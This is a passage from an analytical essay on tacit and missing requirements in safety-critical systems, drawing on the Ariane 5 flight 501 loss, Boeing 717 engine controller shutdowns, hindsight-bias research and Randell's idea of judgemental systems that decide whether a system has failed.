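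The project's partners jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, but they did not foresee the consequences. *Software Engineering Case Studies* (Sommerville, 2004) explains that Ariane 5 had no use for the function, so there was no requirement for it and no test of it. The larger simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real units.

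### Rival readings of the accident

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software". In 1998, Ladkin reconstructed an argument by Ken Garlington, an engineer with experience of flight controls at Lockheed, that the loss was due to a requirements error. The programmers had written the program to Ariane 4's requirements. Nobody transferred the limit on BH to the Ariane 5 specification, and the limit conflicted with the planned trajectory described in other Ariane 5 requirements. On this argument, the remedy would be a better requirements process, including tests of the integrated system.

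Ladkin was very sympathetic to this conclusion but still partly blamed the programming language. If it had forced the programmers to write "no handler" next to the unprotected conversion, safety reviewers could have seen the gap in the code. He accepted that they might still have skimmed over it.

Garlington was replying to Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), whose *Put it in the contract* called the accident a "reuse specification error". They said that the limit on BH appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. They argued that every reusable piece of software should carry a contract that explicitly states the inputs the software can accept, and that such a contract would probably have prevented the crash. A contract would have been easier to find than the document, but somebody would still have had to compare it with the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave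 out of the specification.

Jézéquel and Meyer also thought the original analysis of BH had been right for Ariane 4. The Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables, and concluded that nobody had fully understood what values BH could reach after lift-off. So the assumption was true of Ariane 4, but the engineers had not properly established this.

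Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, denied that this was a software error. The rocket would have crashed in the same way if a custom chip, rather than software, had converted the number to 16 bits. The necessary range depended on the physics of the flight, which programmers could not be expected to know. Like Garlington, Le Lann blamed the requirements, but he also blamed the design of the whole computing system, whose two identical units protected against random breakdowns but not against a mistake that both contained.

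Johnson and Holloway make a more general objection in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, where they quote Ladkin's passage as an example of an excessive focus on requirements. After an accident, one can always say that the engineers would have prevented the problem if they had known about it, so a requirement must have been missing. They regard this reasoning as a form of hindsight bias. They also show how much the share of bugs attributed to requirements depends on classification. One analysis of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, but an earlier study of more than 16,000, which used a much finer classification, attributed only 8%.

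One of their cases is an airliner engine that shut down about three and a half minutes after full take-off power. Both channels of the engine controller had failed, one because of corrupted memory and the other apparently because of cracked solder joints. The way engineers had filled the unused memory made the corruption more likely. This could count as a missing requirement, a detail of design, or a violation of an existing requirement to tolerate corrupted memory.

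The Ariane 5 failure can fairly be called a "requirements error", but much of the trouble lay in written requirements. One required the alignment program to keep running after lift-off. Another required the processor to shut down after any exception, on the assumption that exceptions came from random hardware faults. According to the Board, the unit's supplier was only following its specification. Both requirements conflicted with a tacit one, that the unit keep supplying usable data throughout an Ariane 5 flight.

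### What makes an unstated requirement real

Before the launch, nobody on the project seems to have thought "the unit must cope with Ariane 5's horizontal velocity." If it was still a requirement, something other than a document or a thought must have made it one. Three things could plausibly have done so.

One test of whether an unwritten requirement existed is whether people would have agreed to it if asked. This works well for obvious requirements, and Harel and colleagues similarly describe well-known but undocumented requirements as ones that everyone involved would explain correctly "if asked". But the answer can depend on how the question is put. The Ariane partners would surely have agreed that the inertial reference unit must work throughout the flight, yet they also agreed to leave the trajectory data that would have shown whether it could out of the unit's requirements.

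Asking can also change what people want. In a study by Ferrari and colleagues, a physician told an analyst that his system should reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists, then gave an example that did not fit this goal. When the analyst pointed out the inconsistency, the physician hesitated for ten seconds and said the main objective was instead to help general practitioners recognise severe disease. It is unclear which objective he would have agreed to an hour earlier.

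A second answer is that requirements follow from people's interests, such as staying alive, which explains how a requirement can exist before anyone thinks of it. This answer also covers people whom nobody would have asked, such as those in a car that collides with a large sport utility vehicle. On this view, the Ariane requirement existed before the launch because all the partners had an interest in a rocket that stayed on course.

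The third answer is that the requirement comes into existence when a court, an inquiry or the public judges the failure. That would explain why nobody could find it beforehand. It partly fits the electric wheelchair case, since the manufacturer learned only in court that complying with the specification was not enough. But the court held that the specification should have been stricter, which makes sense only if the requirement already applied when the engineers wrote the specification.

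Suppose a lift's specification omits what the lift should do when the fire alarm sounds. A resident who uses a wheelchair on the eighth floor wants it to keep running. Her neighbours want it to stop, in case it opens its doors onto the fire. If a requirement depends on the residents' assent, there is none here unless somebody adds a rule for counting votes. The engineer can make more progress by considering the residents' interests, because they all need to get out alive, and a protected lift under the fire brigade's control might serve them all. If no such design is possible, somebody has to weigh her interests against theirs. A court could settle the matter after a fire, but the engineer needs an answer before anyone is hurt, and another court might decide differently.

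The X-31 project accepted a risk when it decided not to heat the airspeed probe that later iced up. If a requirement depends on assent, there was no requirement to cope with ice, at least as far as the project's managers were concerned. If it depends only on the pilot's interest in a controllable aircraft, there would be such a requirement even if the pilot understood the danger and chose to fly. The third answer gives a stranger result. Fuller first blamed a software bug and then withdrew the charge, so a requirement to detect ice would have come into existence and then disappeared when he changed his mind. A defender could say that only official verdicts count, but then a mishap that no official examines could not violate any tacit requirement.

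The account based on interests does best in these tests if it includes an exception for people who knowingly accept a risk to themselves. The exception would not have applied to the Ariane partners, who did not understand what they were accepting. The account also fits the definition of a requirement as something people need. On this account, what people say when asked is evidence of their interests, and a court's verdict makes a requirement enforceable but does not create it. The account has no rule for weighing one person's interests against another's.

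### Bringing tacit requirements out

Engineers use the term *elicitation* for finding out what people need. The table gives a rough judgement of which tacit requirements each of four elicitation methods can uncover, based on how the methods work rather than on trials comparing them.

| Method | Too obvious to state | Hard to put into words | Inherited with a design | Never thought of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
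| Interviews | Yes, if a question touches on them | In part | Only if somebody remembers | Occasionally |
| Observation of work | Yes | Yes | Only if they affect the work | Rarely |
| Records of assumptions | If the writer sees a need to record them | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Realistic trials | Yes | Yes, if users see the result | Yes | Sometimes |

Interviews are the most common method. Ferrari and colleagues held 34 of them with 18 people, who played customers with ideas for new software. Whenever the analyst found a remark unclear or inconsistent with what he had understood so far, he treated it as a clue and asked about it. He also repeated the customer's account in his own words, which exposed misunderstandings he had not noticed. The researchers collected 232 ambiguous remarks and classified what each had helped to uncover:

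| What the remark led to | Customers who were computer scientists | Customers who were experts in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement | 59% | 15% |
| An unstated fact about the field | 12% | 61% |
| An unstated goal | 4% | 8% |
| Something neither person had known | 16% | 12% |
| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

The computer scientists often assumed that the analyst had understood a requirement from the context, while the other experts left out facts about their own field. These figures do not measure how well interviews work. Ferrari and colleagues did the classification themselves and say that the numbers do not validate their ideas. The percentages also cover only remarks that the analyst noticed, so they omit cases where he misunderstood a customer without realising it or where the customer said nothing connected with a tacit requirement.

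Practitioners may not notice such gaps either. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at twelve companies, identified tacit knowledge as a difficulty in elicitation. None of the earlier studies it compared its results with had done so, possibly because people asked about their difficulties mention the ones they notice.

Observation suits skills that people cannot describe. An analyst who spends a shift with a plant operator can see the operator walk over to a pump before any alarm sounds, and ask why. Johnson and Holloway list the lack of such first-hand detail among the usual problems of early development and say that interviews and existing documents alone cannot supply it. But observation reveals little about a system that does not exist yet, and a rare emergency may not happen while the analyst is watching. *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit* (Gacitua,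 Ma and colleagues) says that engineers do not apply the available techniques everywhere, so tacit knowledge still harms the quality of requirements.

Written records are the natural remedy for inherited assumptions. The Ariane Board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in its flight software about the values supplied by equipment, check the range of every variable, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also wanted suppliers of critical equipment to declare the limits of their products. A declaration for the inertial unit would have helped reveal the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. But the engineers had already considered BH and judged it safe, so a record might have repeated their mistake. The Board therefore asked for outside reviewers to examine the substance of each argument rather than just confirm that someone had made a check.

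Harel and colleagues want to automate part of this review by comparing a system's documents and code with general knowledge of its field. They tried the idea in what they call rudimentary experiments with ChatGPT, meant only to show that it was feasible. They note that a human expert reading a diagram tends to check what is there, because little in it points to what is missing.

More recent research has tried to help the interviewer. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) covers generating questions from what an interviewee has said, and *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) covers the scripts that interviewers follow. Better questions should help most with requirements that people could state but have not, and less with skills they cannot describe. *ReqBrain* (2025) uses a language model to generate requirements. It might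 produce one that neither the customer nor the analyst had considered, but somebody would still have to recognise that it mattered. Any of these tools could produce clear or relevant output without uncovering tacit requirements, so a convincing test would use a project whose omissions the experimenters already knew and count how many the tool found.

Realistic tests can expose a missing requirement that nobody suspects. After the Ariane accident, engineers ran the inertial unit's software in a simulation using the actual trajectory of flight 501, and the simulation reproduced the whole chain of events. The Board concluded that a ground test based on the predicted flight, with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable, would have exposed the problem before launch. Testers could have found it without thinking of BH, but they would have needed the trajectory data that the partners had left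 out of the specification.

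## What hindsight shows and how it misleads

Some requirements come to light only after an accident. Ladkin observed of his imagined airliner crash that people who say afterwards that the aircraft shouldn't have crashed are stating part of its supposed use. The crash alone doesn't show that the missing requirement explains it, or that the designers should have thought of that requirement, though people often claim one or the other.

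*Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example of a requirement found in this way. A water supply normally had enough pressure for firefighting, and an alarm sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could make another supply available. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm met its stated requirement, to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

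### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. In the first, people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff did not tell one group the actual outcome. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them had false information.

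| Outcome of the war | Average estimate by the group told nothing | Average estimate by the group told of this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every group gave a higher probability to the outcome it had been told about, whether or not the information was true. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant.

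Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Suppose an engineer thinks that a new aircraft is equally likely to be sound, with a crash risk of one in a million per flight, or flawed, with a risk of one in a thousand. If it crashes on its first flight, the odds that it was flawed rise to 1,000 to 1. She can rightly conclude that the flight was riskier than she had thought, but not that she had known this, because before the flight she thought the two possibilities equally likely.

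Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that second mistake. He asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to estimate how people who did not know it had answered. In both experiments, they overestimated how much people could have known without being told the outcome. Most were unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

Later research confirmed the effect but found that it is usually modest. In 1991 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found a small average effect. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that an average person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people do without that knowledge. These results show that an investigator's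 sense of how obvious the danger was is poor evidence of how obvious it was to the designers, although they do not show that any particular accident was unforeseeable.

### From an accident to a missing requirement

Johnson and Holloway apply the term "hindsight bias" to a different mistake in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*. The reasoning they criticise has four steps:

1. An accident happened because of some problem in the system.
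2. The engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it.
3. They therefore did not know about it.
4. The process of finding out the requirements therefore failed.

The second step is sometimes false. The X-31 team, for example, knew that the aircraft's airspeed probe had no heating and accepted the risk. The fourth step does not follow from the third even when the engineers were ignorant. They may have written the right requirement but not known that the finished product violated it, perhaps because a test was too weak or a part deteriorated in service.

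This is a logical error, and a person without Fischhoff's bias could still make it. But the two mistakes reinforce each other. Anyone who overestimates how foreseeable a problem was will more readily believe that a competent requirements process would have caught it.

Every accident violates something people need, so every accident involves a requirement. That does not show that the requirement was missing from the written specification. And because all accidents involve a requirement in this sense, its involvement gives an investigator no reason to examine the requirements process before the factory or the maintenance records.

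Johnson and Holloway identify related errors. An analyst may assume that the requirements work was poor because the accident report contains no evidence that it was good. Another may trace a cause back to the start of a project and assume it is the deepest because it came first. Researchers also have an interest in claiming that their own technique would have prevented an accident, and such claims are hard to test. Johnson and Holloway mention an experiment in which researchers put faults into a two-channel design and found them with a modelling method. The experiment showed that the method can detect such faults, but not that engineers using it would have prevented a particular accident.

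People make the same kind of inference about organisations. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter from Johnson's handbook on incident reporting, criticises investigators who assume that a company must have a "pathological" attitude to safety because it has had a severe accident. One of its cases is a fire on the research ship Aurora Australis, which started when a split fuel line let diesel reach hot turbochargers. The company had kept no record of any approval for the flexible hoses on its engines, which looks like indifference, but the hoses were part of one of its several attempts to solve its problems with fuel pipes.

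### The Boeing 717 engine controllers

Johnson and Holloway develop their argument through the engine shutdown mentioned earlier, which happened to a Boeing 717 climbing out of Launceston, Tasmania, on 4 October 2002. The right engine had an electronic controller with two channels, either of which could take over if the other failed. A spring closed the fuel valve whenever the controller stopped powering it. When both channels failed, the valve closed and the engine stopped. The crew landed using the left engine.

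The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *Safety Action* (2003), describes a slow search for the cause. Initial tests could not reproduce the double failure. A temperature test then produced memory errors in channel A when the unit's internal temperature was −2 °C or lower. Engineers had filled the unused memory with binary 1s, and some had turned into 0s. The controller checked its memory by adding up all the values, so the change made the total wrong and degraded the channel. A vibration test later confirmed a fault in channel B, where examiners found cracked solder joints at five resistors.

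Someone looking only for missing requirements would concentrate on channel A. The programmers' domain assumption that the unused memory would keep its contents was false, so the specification should have required the channel to tolerate a change in those contents. One of the manufacturer's remedies fits this account. In January 2003 it issued a software modification that filled the unused memory with 0s, which made a failed memory check less likely.

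That account leaves out channel B, which could have kept the engine running if its joints had been sound. It also does not explain two similar events in the following weeks:

| Date in 2002 | Engine | Controller's hours in use | Memory fault reported | Resistors with cracked joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Right engine, Australian aircraft | 427 | Yes, in channel A | 5 in channel B |
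| 24 November | Left engine, same aircraft | 4,686 | No | 6 in channel A, 4 in channel B |
| 30 November | Right engine, American aircraft | About 6,700 | No | 5 in channel A, 10 in channel B |

All three controllers had cracked joints, but the ATSB reported a memory fault in only one of them. Changing the contents of the unused memory would not have repaired the joints in the other two.

The manufacturer believed the joints cracked because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as the temperature changed. Both channels used identical resistor packages, so the same stress could disable both. This undermines the usual argument for having two channels. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But if one in ten of a channel's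 failures has a cause that also disables the other, the chance is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times greater. The ATSB warned that reliability calculations for the real controllers might be inaccurate, because nobody yet knew how fast the cracks grew.

Maintenance staff also had little warning, because some intermittent faults could degrade a channel without producing a maintenance message. The manufacturer planned to correct this in the next version of the software. Another ATSB report, also titled *Safety Action* (2001), describes a similar earlier case, in which a different Boeing 717 lost an engine near Melbourne in February 2001. Faults in the fuel metering unit had probably already degraded one channel when the other began to reset itself repeatedly. The manufacturer then gave the codes for those faults a higher priority, so that crews would learn of the faults and airlines would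 repair them sooner.

According to the ATSB, the aviation authority ordered the operator to review all fault codes daily on 29 November 2002, five days after the second shutdown that year. The operator had reviewed the codes on its own initiative after the first shutdown, but only for three days. Johnson and Holloway place the order immediately after the first shutdown and find it remarkable that the second still happened. Their dating error makes the authority's reasonable response look as if it had failed.

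This mistake does not affect Johnson and Holloway's main argument. They accept that the controller had requirements problems but point out that the remedies also covered soldering, maintenance and warnings to crews. None of the official recommendations dealt with how engineers should work out requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be missing a chance to improve future products, or may think that perfect requirements are impossible and that making existing aircraft safe is more useful.

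One could still describe the shared weakness as a missing requirement that no single cause should disable both channels. That requirement is sensible, and the ATSB report does not establish whether the specification contained it. Even if it did, someone would have needed knowledge of materials and suitable tests to discover that these resistors violated it.

### How often requirements are to blame

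The belief that most failures come from requirements rests partly on statistics. The studies behind them count different things:

| Study | What it counted | Result for requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator | 34 control-system incidents | 44% had inadequate specification as their primary cause |
| Robyn Lutz | 209 safety-related software errors on two spacecraft | Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the errors that involved understanding requirements |
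| Otto Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports from seven embedded-system projects | 24% |
| Boris Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports from software funded by the US government | 8% |
| NASA | 55 aerospace incidents | 40% of software errors came from absent code, which includes missing requirements |

The HSE figure comes from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet whose incident analysis dates from 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the full breakdown, in which inadequate specification is followed by changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). Johnson and Holloway attribute different figures to the booklet, including 40% for requirements and 26% for hardware failures.

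The difference affects more than four percentage points. HSE's categories are stages in a system's life, and hardware failure is not one of them. An investigator using them would have to attribute the cracked joints to specification, design or maintenance. With the categories Johnson and Holloway give, they could count as a hardware failure.

Inadequate specification was the largest category, but the correct figure, 44%, represents 15 of 34 incidents, which is less than half. The tutorial slides *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* nevertheless cite the 44% in support of the statement that "most accidents are caused by poor requirements". If the 34 were a random sample of all control-system incidents, the true share could plausibly lie between 29% and 61%. They probably were not a random sample, since HSE wanted case studies that showed how people could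 have prevented obvious defects.

The claims about Lutz's research are harder to defend. In his paper on correctness, Ladkin attributed over 95% of the failures she studied to gaps in specifications. In his 1998 analysis of Ariane 5, which Johnson and Holloway quote, he put requirements errors at "over 90%" of failures in safety-critical systems, and acknowledged that the study behind this figure had "become folklore". Neither percentage appears in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which summarises her study in detail. The study could not have established such a share of system failures in any case. It covered only software errors, not hardware failures, and engineers found those errors in testing, before the software had caused any failure in service.

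Lutz's method also shows how one error can support different conclusions. For each error, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake led to that, and what weakness in the development process made the mistake more likely. She found that 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo were "behavioural" faults, in which the software did not follow its functional requirements. The main human mistake behind these faults was failing to recognise or understand the requirements, and the most common process weakness was that nobody had identified some of them. The same error can therefore be described as a program's failure to follow a requirement, a programmer's misunderstanding of it, or a missing requirement.

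Her comparison between types of error is more informative than any single percentage. Safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, whereas other errors more often came from design. She applied one method to both groups, so the comparison depends less on how far back the analyst traces the causes, but it covers only two spacecraft.

Most of the 24% of bug reports that Vinter attributed to requirements concerned requirements that people had stated. Of that 24%, 48% involved misunderstandings, 27% changed requirements, and 19% missing constraints. Missing constraints therefore account for about 4.6% of all his reports. These figures are approximate at best, since the nine main categories that Johnson and Holloway reproduce add up to 103%.

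Johnson and Holloway think Vinter's share is three times Beizer's because Vinter sorted bugs into nine broad categories, while Beizer used several dozen terms. This is plausible if analysts with few categories use "requirements" for anything they cannot place elsewhere. But a more detailed scheme need not give a lower total, because one can add its smaller categories of requirements problems together. The projects also differed. To separate the effect of the categories from that of the projects, someone would have to classify one set of bug reports by both schemes, preferably with several analysts working independently. Johnson and Holloway report no such test.

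NASA's classification avoids part of the problem by describing how software behaved during an incident. Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, notes that the root cause may lie outside the software and that the classification does not cover why the software was programmed that way. The 40% figure for absent code is therefore not a count of missing requirements, since some of those programs may have lacked code for a requirement that was in the specification.

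Other schemes trace causes further back. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* defines root causes as generally failings of management, planning or organisation. Leveson likewise distinguishes the flawed O-ring that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger from systemic factors such as poor decisions and poor reporting of problems. By these standards, even a missing requirement is usually an intermediate cause, because somebody can ask why the organisation missed it. The available studies support the view that requirements problems are common and worth looking for, but they don't yield one true percentage, because the result depends on what the analyst counts and how far back the analysis goes.

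### Learning, explaining and blaming

People use hindsight to learn that a requirement exists, to explain an accident and to blame the designers. Each use needs different evidence, and much of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

We can establish that a requirement exists by showing that people need something and that the system can fail to provide it. The silent fire alarm showed both, and nobody had to know how often such errors happen or whether the designers could have predicted this one. An imagined accident, such as Ladkin's airliner, can reveal a requirement equally well. The hindsight bias Fischhoff described does little harm here, because the requirement depends on what people need, not on how likely the event seemed.

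A missing requirement helps to explain an accident only if the accident would not have happened had the specification contained the requirement and the system met it. In the shutdown near Launceston, a working channel A would probably have kept the engine running despite the cracks in channel B. The lack of a requirement to tolerate the memory fault is therefore part of the explanation. The cracked joints are also part of it, and only they help to explain all three shutdowns. Physical tests, recorded data and comparisons between similar events can support such conclusions, but a requirement's absence from a document is not enough to support them.

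Blaming someone for an accident requires evidence from before it happened. An investigator has to find out what the designers knew, what they could have discovered with reasonable effort, and whether they had the authority and a practical way to act. The answers can differ between defects in the same controller. After the event near Melbourne in 2001, the manufacturer had reason to check whether channels could degrade unnoticed in other ways. But that event involved no cracked joints, so it doesn't show that anyone should have foreseen them. An investigator would need design calculations, earlier test results or reports of cracks from other fleets to show that.

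Ignored warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. An investigator who knows about the cracks will notice a memo about solder and pass over fifty memos about other parts that caused no trouble. To assess the warning fairly, the investigator has to consider how that memo compared with the other fifty at the time.

Fischhoff's experimental design suggests a way to check such a judgement. An investigator could give the original documents to engineers who have not heard of the accident, ask them to list the main dangers, and see how many find the one that mattered. The irrelevant documents must be included, because people who know the outcome judge relevance differently and could give the answer away by what they select. It may be hard to find engineers who have not heard of a famous accident. The check would still be better than asking an expert witness whether the danger was obvious.

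### Discovered and invented requirements

After an accident, people can easily mistake a rule that would have prevented it for a requirement that had existed all along. The account that bases tacit requirements on people's interests suggests four tests of whether the requirement did exist, though none is decisive alone.

- *Did the need exist before the accident?* The fire alarm passes, because staff relied on it to know when to provide another water supply. Manuals, laws and the purpose of an existing safeguard are also evidence of a need. A wish that somebody formed only after the accident, and that matches no earlier need, fails.
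- *Does the requirement apply beyond the accident?* "Fill unused memory with 0s" is a remedy for one design. "A change in unused memory must not disable a channel" is a better candidate, because engineers can apply it to other controllers and find out whether they comply.
- *Would people still want it after the opposite accident?* After Warsaw, people might demand that reverse thrust be available as soon as one wheel touches the runway. If a reverser had opened in flight because one leg gave a false signal, they might demand the reverse. Neither rule as stated can be the whole requirement. What people needed in both cases was an aircraft that could stop after landing without endangering them in the air.
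- *Did the people at risk knowingly accept the danger?* If the X-31 pilot did, it would be misleading to say that the crash revealed a requirement for a heated probe. Passengers who know nothing of a danger have made no such choice.

A requirement can also be new without being an invention. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied changes that engineers made to the software requirements of seven spacecraft after problems in flight. Engineers added requirements to deal with rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or proved too limited, and the changes were rarely due to errors in the earlier requirements. The main antenna on Galileo, one of the seven, never opened properly, so its engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft to send its data through a smaller one.

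The need to receive data from Jupiter existed before Galileo's launch, but the rules for sending nearly all of it through the small antenna became necessary only when the large one failed. Those rules were therefore not omissions from the original specification, although one could ask whether it should have provided for the loss of the large antenna. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski observe that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements after deployment. An investigator who finds a rule only in the current specification needs to know when it became necessary before calling its earlier absence a mistake.

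## Who decides that a system has failed

Avižienis and colleagues accept that people can dispute whether a service has failed, so somebody has to settle the dispute. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University and one of those colleagues, introduced the concept of a *judgemental system*, meaning any person, device or institution that decides whether another system has failed. He did so because he considered it normally impracticable to list a system's possible failures beforehand, and thought that the specification was often part of the problem.

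### Randell's three systems

Randell (2008) writes in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* that systems "come in threes": the system in question, the environment it interacts with, and the judge. The judge may be a circuit that detects failures while the system runs, an engineer with a specification, or a court of inquiry that meets long afterwards. Judges may disagree, and one judge may reach different verdicts at different times, as Fuller did about the X-31's software. A higher judge may also decide that a judge has failed.

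Several of the cases already described involve judges in this sense:

| Judge | Standard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The error check in Ariane 5's inertial units | Any exception means broken hardware | It shut down two units whose hardware was sound |
| The three computers of the AFTI F-16, judging each other | A computer that disagrees too much is broken | Healthy computers could also disagree |
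| The wheelchair's manufacturer | The written specification | It cleared a chair that had injured its driver |
| The court in the wheelchair case | What a chair for public spaces should withstand | It ruled only after the injury |

In an earlier talk, *Facing Up to Faults*, Randell (2004) said that a system may fail in the sense that another system judges it to have failed, "or could in principle have made" that judgement. The qualification covers failures that nobody notices. An accounting program that has added up wrongly for years has been failing all along, because an auditor could have found the mistake earlier. Without the qualification, the program would begin to fail only on the day an auditor found the mistake. But the qualification is also very broad, since somebody could in principle object to almost anything a system does, and Randell gives no test for which judges to take seriously.

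Morgan (2020), in *Program Specification*, quotes a later message in which Randell adds that the environment is sometimes also the judge. The pilots at Warsaw, for example, depended on the brakes and knew within seconds that they were not slowing down. Morgan replied that engineers often begin with a diagram that shows where the software ends but not where its hardware ends, which makes it hard to work out later which parts can fail independently. A judge also needs this information to distinguish a failure of the braking software from a failure of the braking system. The pilots had evidence only that the system had failed.

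In 2003 Cliff Jones, also at Newcastle, used formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying systems) to define fault, error and failure. His definitions depend on first deciding what counts as a system. He was especially interested in cases where one system, possibly a human one, creates another. A design team, for instance, can be treated as a system that produces a wheelchair. If the team's job was to specify a chair that people could use safely in public, then the team failed when it chose the 1 GHz limit, and that failure put a fault into the chair. The chair failed later, injuring the driver. An inquiry therefore has to judge both the team and the chair, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

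### Judging from incomplete evidence

A court or an inquiry rarely sees everything that happened. Randell and Koutny (2007), in *Failures*, represent this with *occurrence nets*, diagrams that record a single run of a system as conditions and events, with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows connects two events, neither caused the other. A *structured* occurrence net links several such nets, for example one for a system and another for the people who maintain it. Randell's 2008 talk includes a net for a judge, linked to the real history by two relations that show which conditions and events the judge's evidence "retains" and which it "discards". The evidence may also lack some arrows, so the judge may know that two things happened but not whether one caused the other.

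Suppose a customer pays in £100 at a post office. The clerk presses a key to record the deposit, the screen freezes, and she presses the key again.

| What happened | Does the later judge have evidence of it? |
|---|---|
| One customer handed over £100 | No |
| The screen froze | No |
| The clerk pressed the key twice | No |
| The computer recorded two deposits of £100 | Yes |
| The till held £100 less than the computer's total | Yes |

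At least two complete histories fit the evidence. In one, the computer recorded the same deposit twice. In another, two customers paid in £100 each and the clerk took half the money. Drawing the nets shows the judge what evidence would distinguish these histories, such as a log of key presses or the customer's receipt, but not which one is true. Randell and Koutny intended their nets to record evidence about what a system is alleged to have done as well as its actual behaviour. In 2008 Randell said that the theoretical foundations were in place but that much work remained to establish how useful the method was.

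### Relativity, regress and the judge's hidden specification

If failure depends on a judge, the same event can be a failure for one judge and not for another. Let A_J stand for the set of behaviours that judge J would accept. A behaviour b is then a failure relative to J if

b ∉ A_J

where ∉ means "is not in". Nothing in this formula prevents a manufacturer from appointing itself as J and accepting whatever its product does.

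Randell accepts this relativity and defines a dependable system as one whose failures are not unacceptably frequent or severe "from some given viewpoint". The best defence of this definition is that a relative claim can still be true or false. Speed is also relative, but the law measures it against the road, so a driver cannot contest a fine by measuring hers against another vehicle. Likewise, once a judge's standard is clear, people can check whether a behaviour meets it, and a manufacturer that applies its own standard has shown only that the product meets that standard. The pilots and the safety manager wanted different rules for the reversers, and on this view the reversers at Warsaw failed by the pilots' standard and worked by hers. The defence does not establish whose standard should count, and the idea of a judgemental system does not help answer that question. Answering it requires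 a separate account of what people need, such as the one based on their interests.

Randell's remark that judges can fail leads to a regress. If a second judge has to decide whether the first has failed, a third may have to judge the second, and no judge's verdict is beyond question. One can reply that a verdict may be correct even if nobody has confirmed it, just as a thermometer may be accurate before anyone calibrates it. The regress then rules out certainty but not correct verdicts. This reply assumes that verdicts can be right or wrong about something other than further verdicts, which is another reason to want a standard based on people's needs.

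Institutions end the regress of judges checking other judges by giving one of them the final word. Extra judges, like the second channel in the Boeing 717's engine controller, help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same misleading record, the extra judges may increase confidence in the verdict without making it more likely to be correct.

A judge can decide that a system has failed without having a list of every acceptable behaviour in mind. This answers the remaining objection to Randell's A_J, which is that it seems to assume the judge already has the complete specification that engineers could not write down. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a landing can combine in more than a billion ways, but a court of inquiry has to rule only on the combination that occurred, and it may have had no view about that combination until somebody described it. People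 can often recognise an outcome as unacceptable even if they would never have thought to forbid it.

This reply works well for courts but poorly for detector circuits. Engineers have to give a circuit its rule before the system runs, so they must still foresee which behaviours the rule should reject. The reply also gives little help to designers, who need to know what to build before a judge sees it. And if a judge has never written down a standard, other people will find it hard to tell whether today's verdict is consistent with last year's.

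### How courts judge a product without a full specification

Courts have long been able to decide that a product was inadequate without a complete description of an adequate one. The following discussion illustrates three of the legal tests for this by applying them to the electric wheelchair that drove off a subway platform. The results are not the reasoning of the court that heard the case.

In England, the Sale of Goods Act 1979 adds certain terms to a contract of sale whether or not the parties wrote them down. Goods sold by a business must be reasonably fit for any purpose the buyer has made known, expressly or by implication, unless the buyer did not rely, or could not reasonably have relied, on the seller's skill or judgement. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar rule for consumers. Someone who buys a wheelchair for getting around a city has made that purpose known without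 mentioning telephone masts. A chair that moves by itself near a mast is not reasonably fit for that purpose, regardless of the manufacturer's 1 GHz limit.

The term does not cover needs that the seller could not have known about. In *Griffiths v Peter Conway* (1939), a woman with unusually sensitive skin developed dermatitis from a tweed coat. She lost because the coat would not have harmed a normal wearer and she had not told the shop about her skin. If the wheelchair's owner had planned to use it beside a powerful radar transmitter without telling the seller, she might have lost for the same reason. As in a requirements interview, the seller is responsible for understanding what any competent analyst would have understood, and the buyer is responsible for mentioning any needs peculiar to her.

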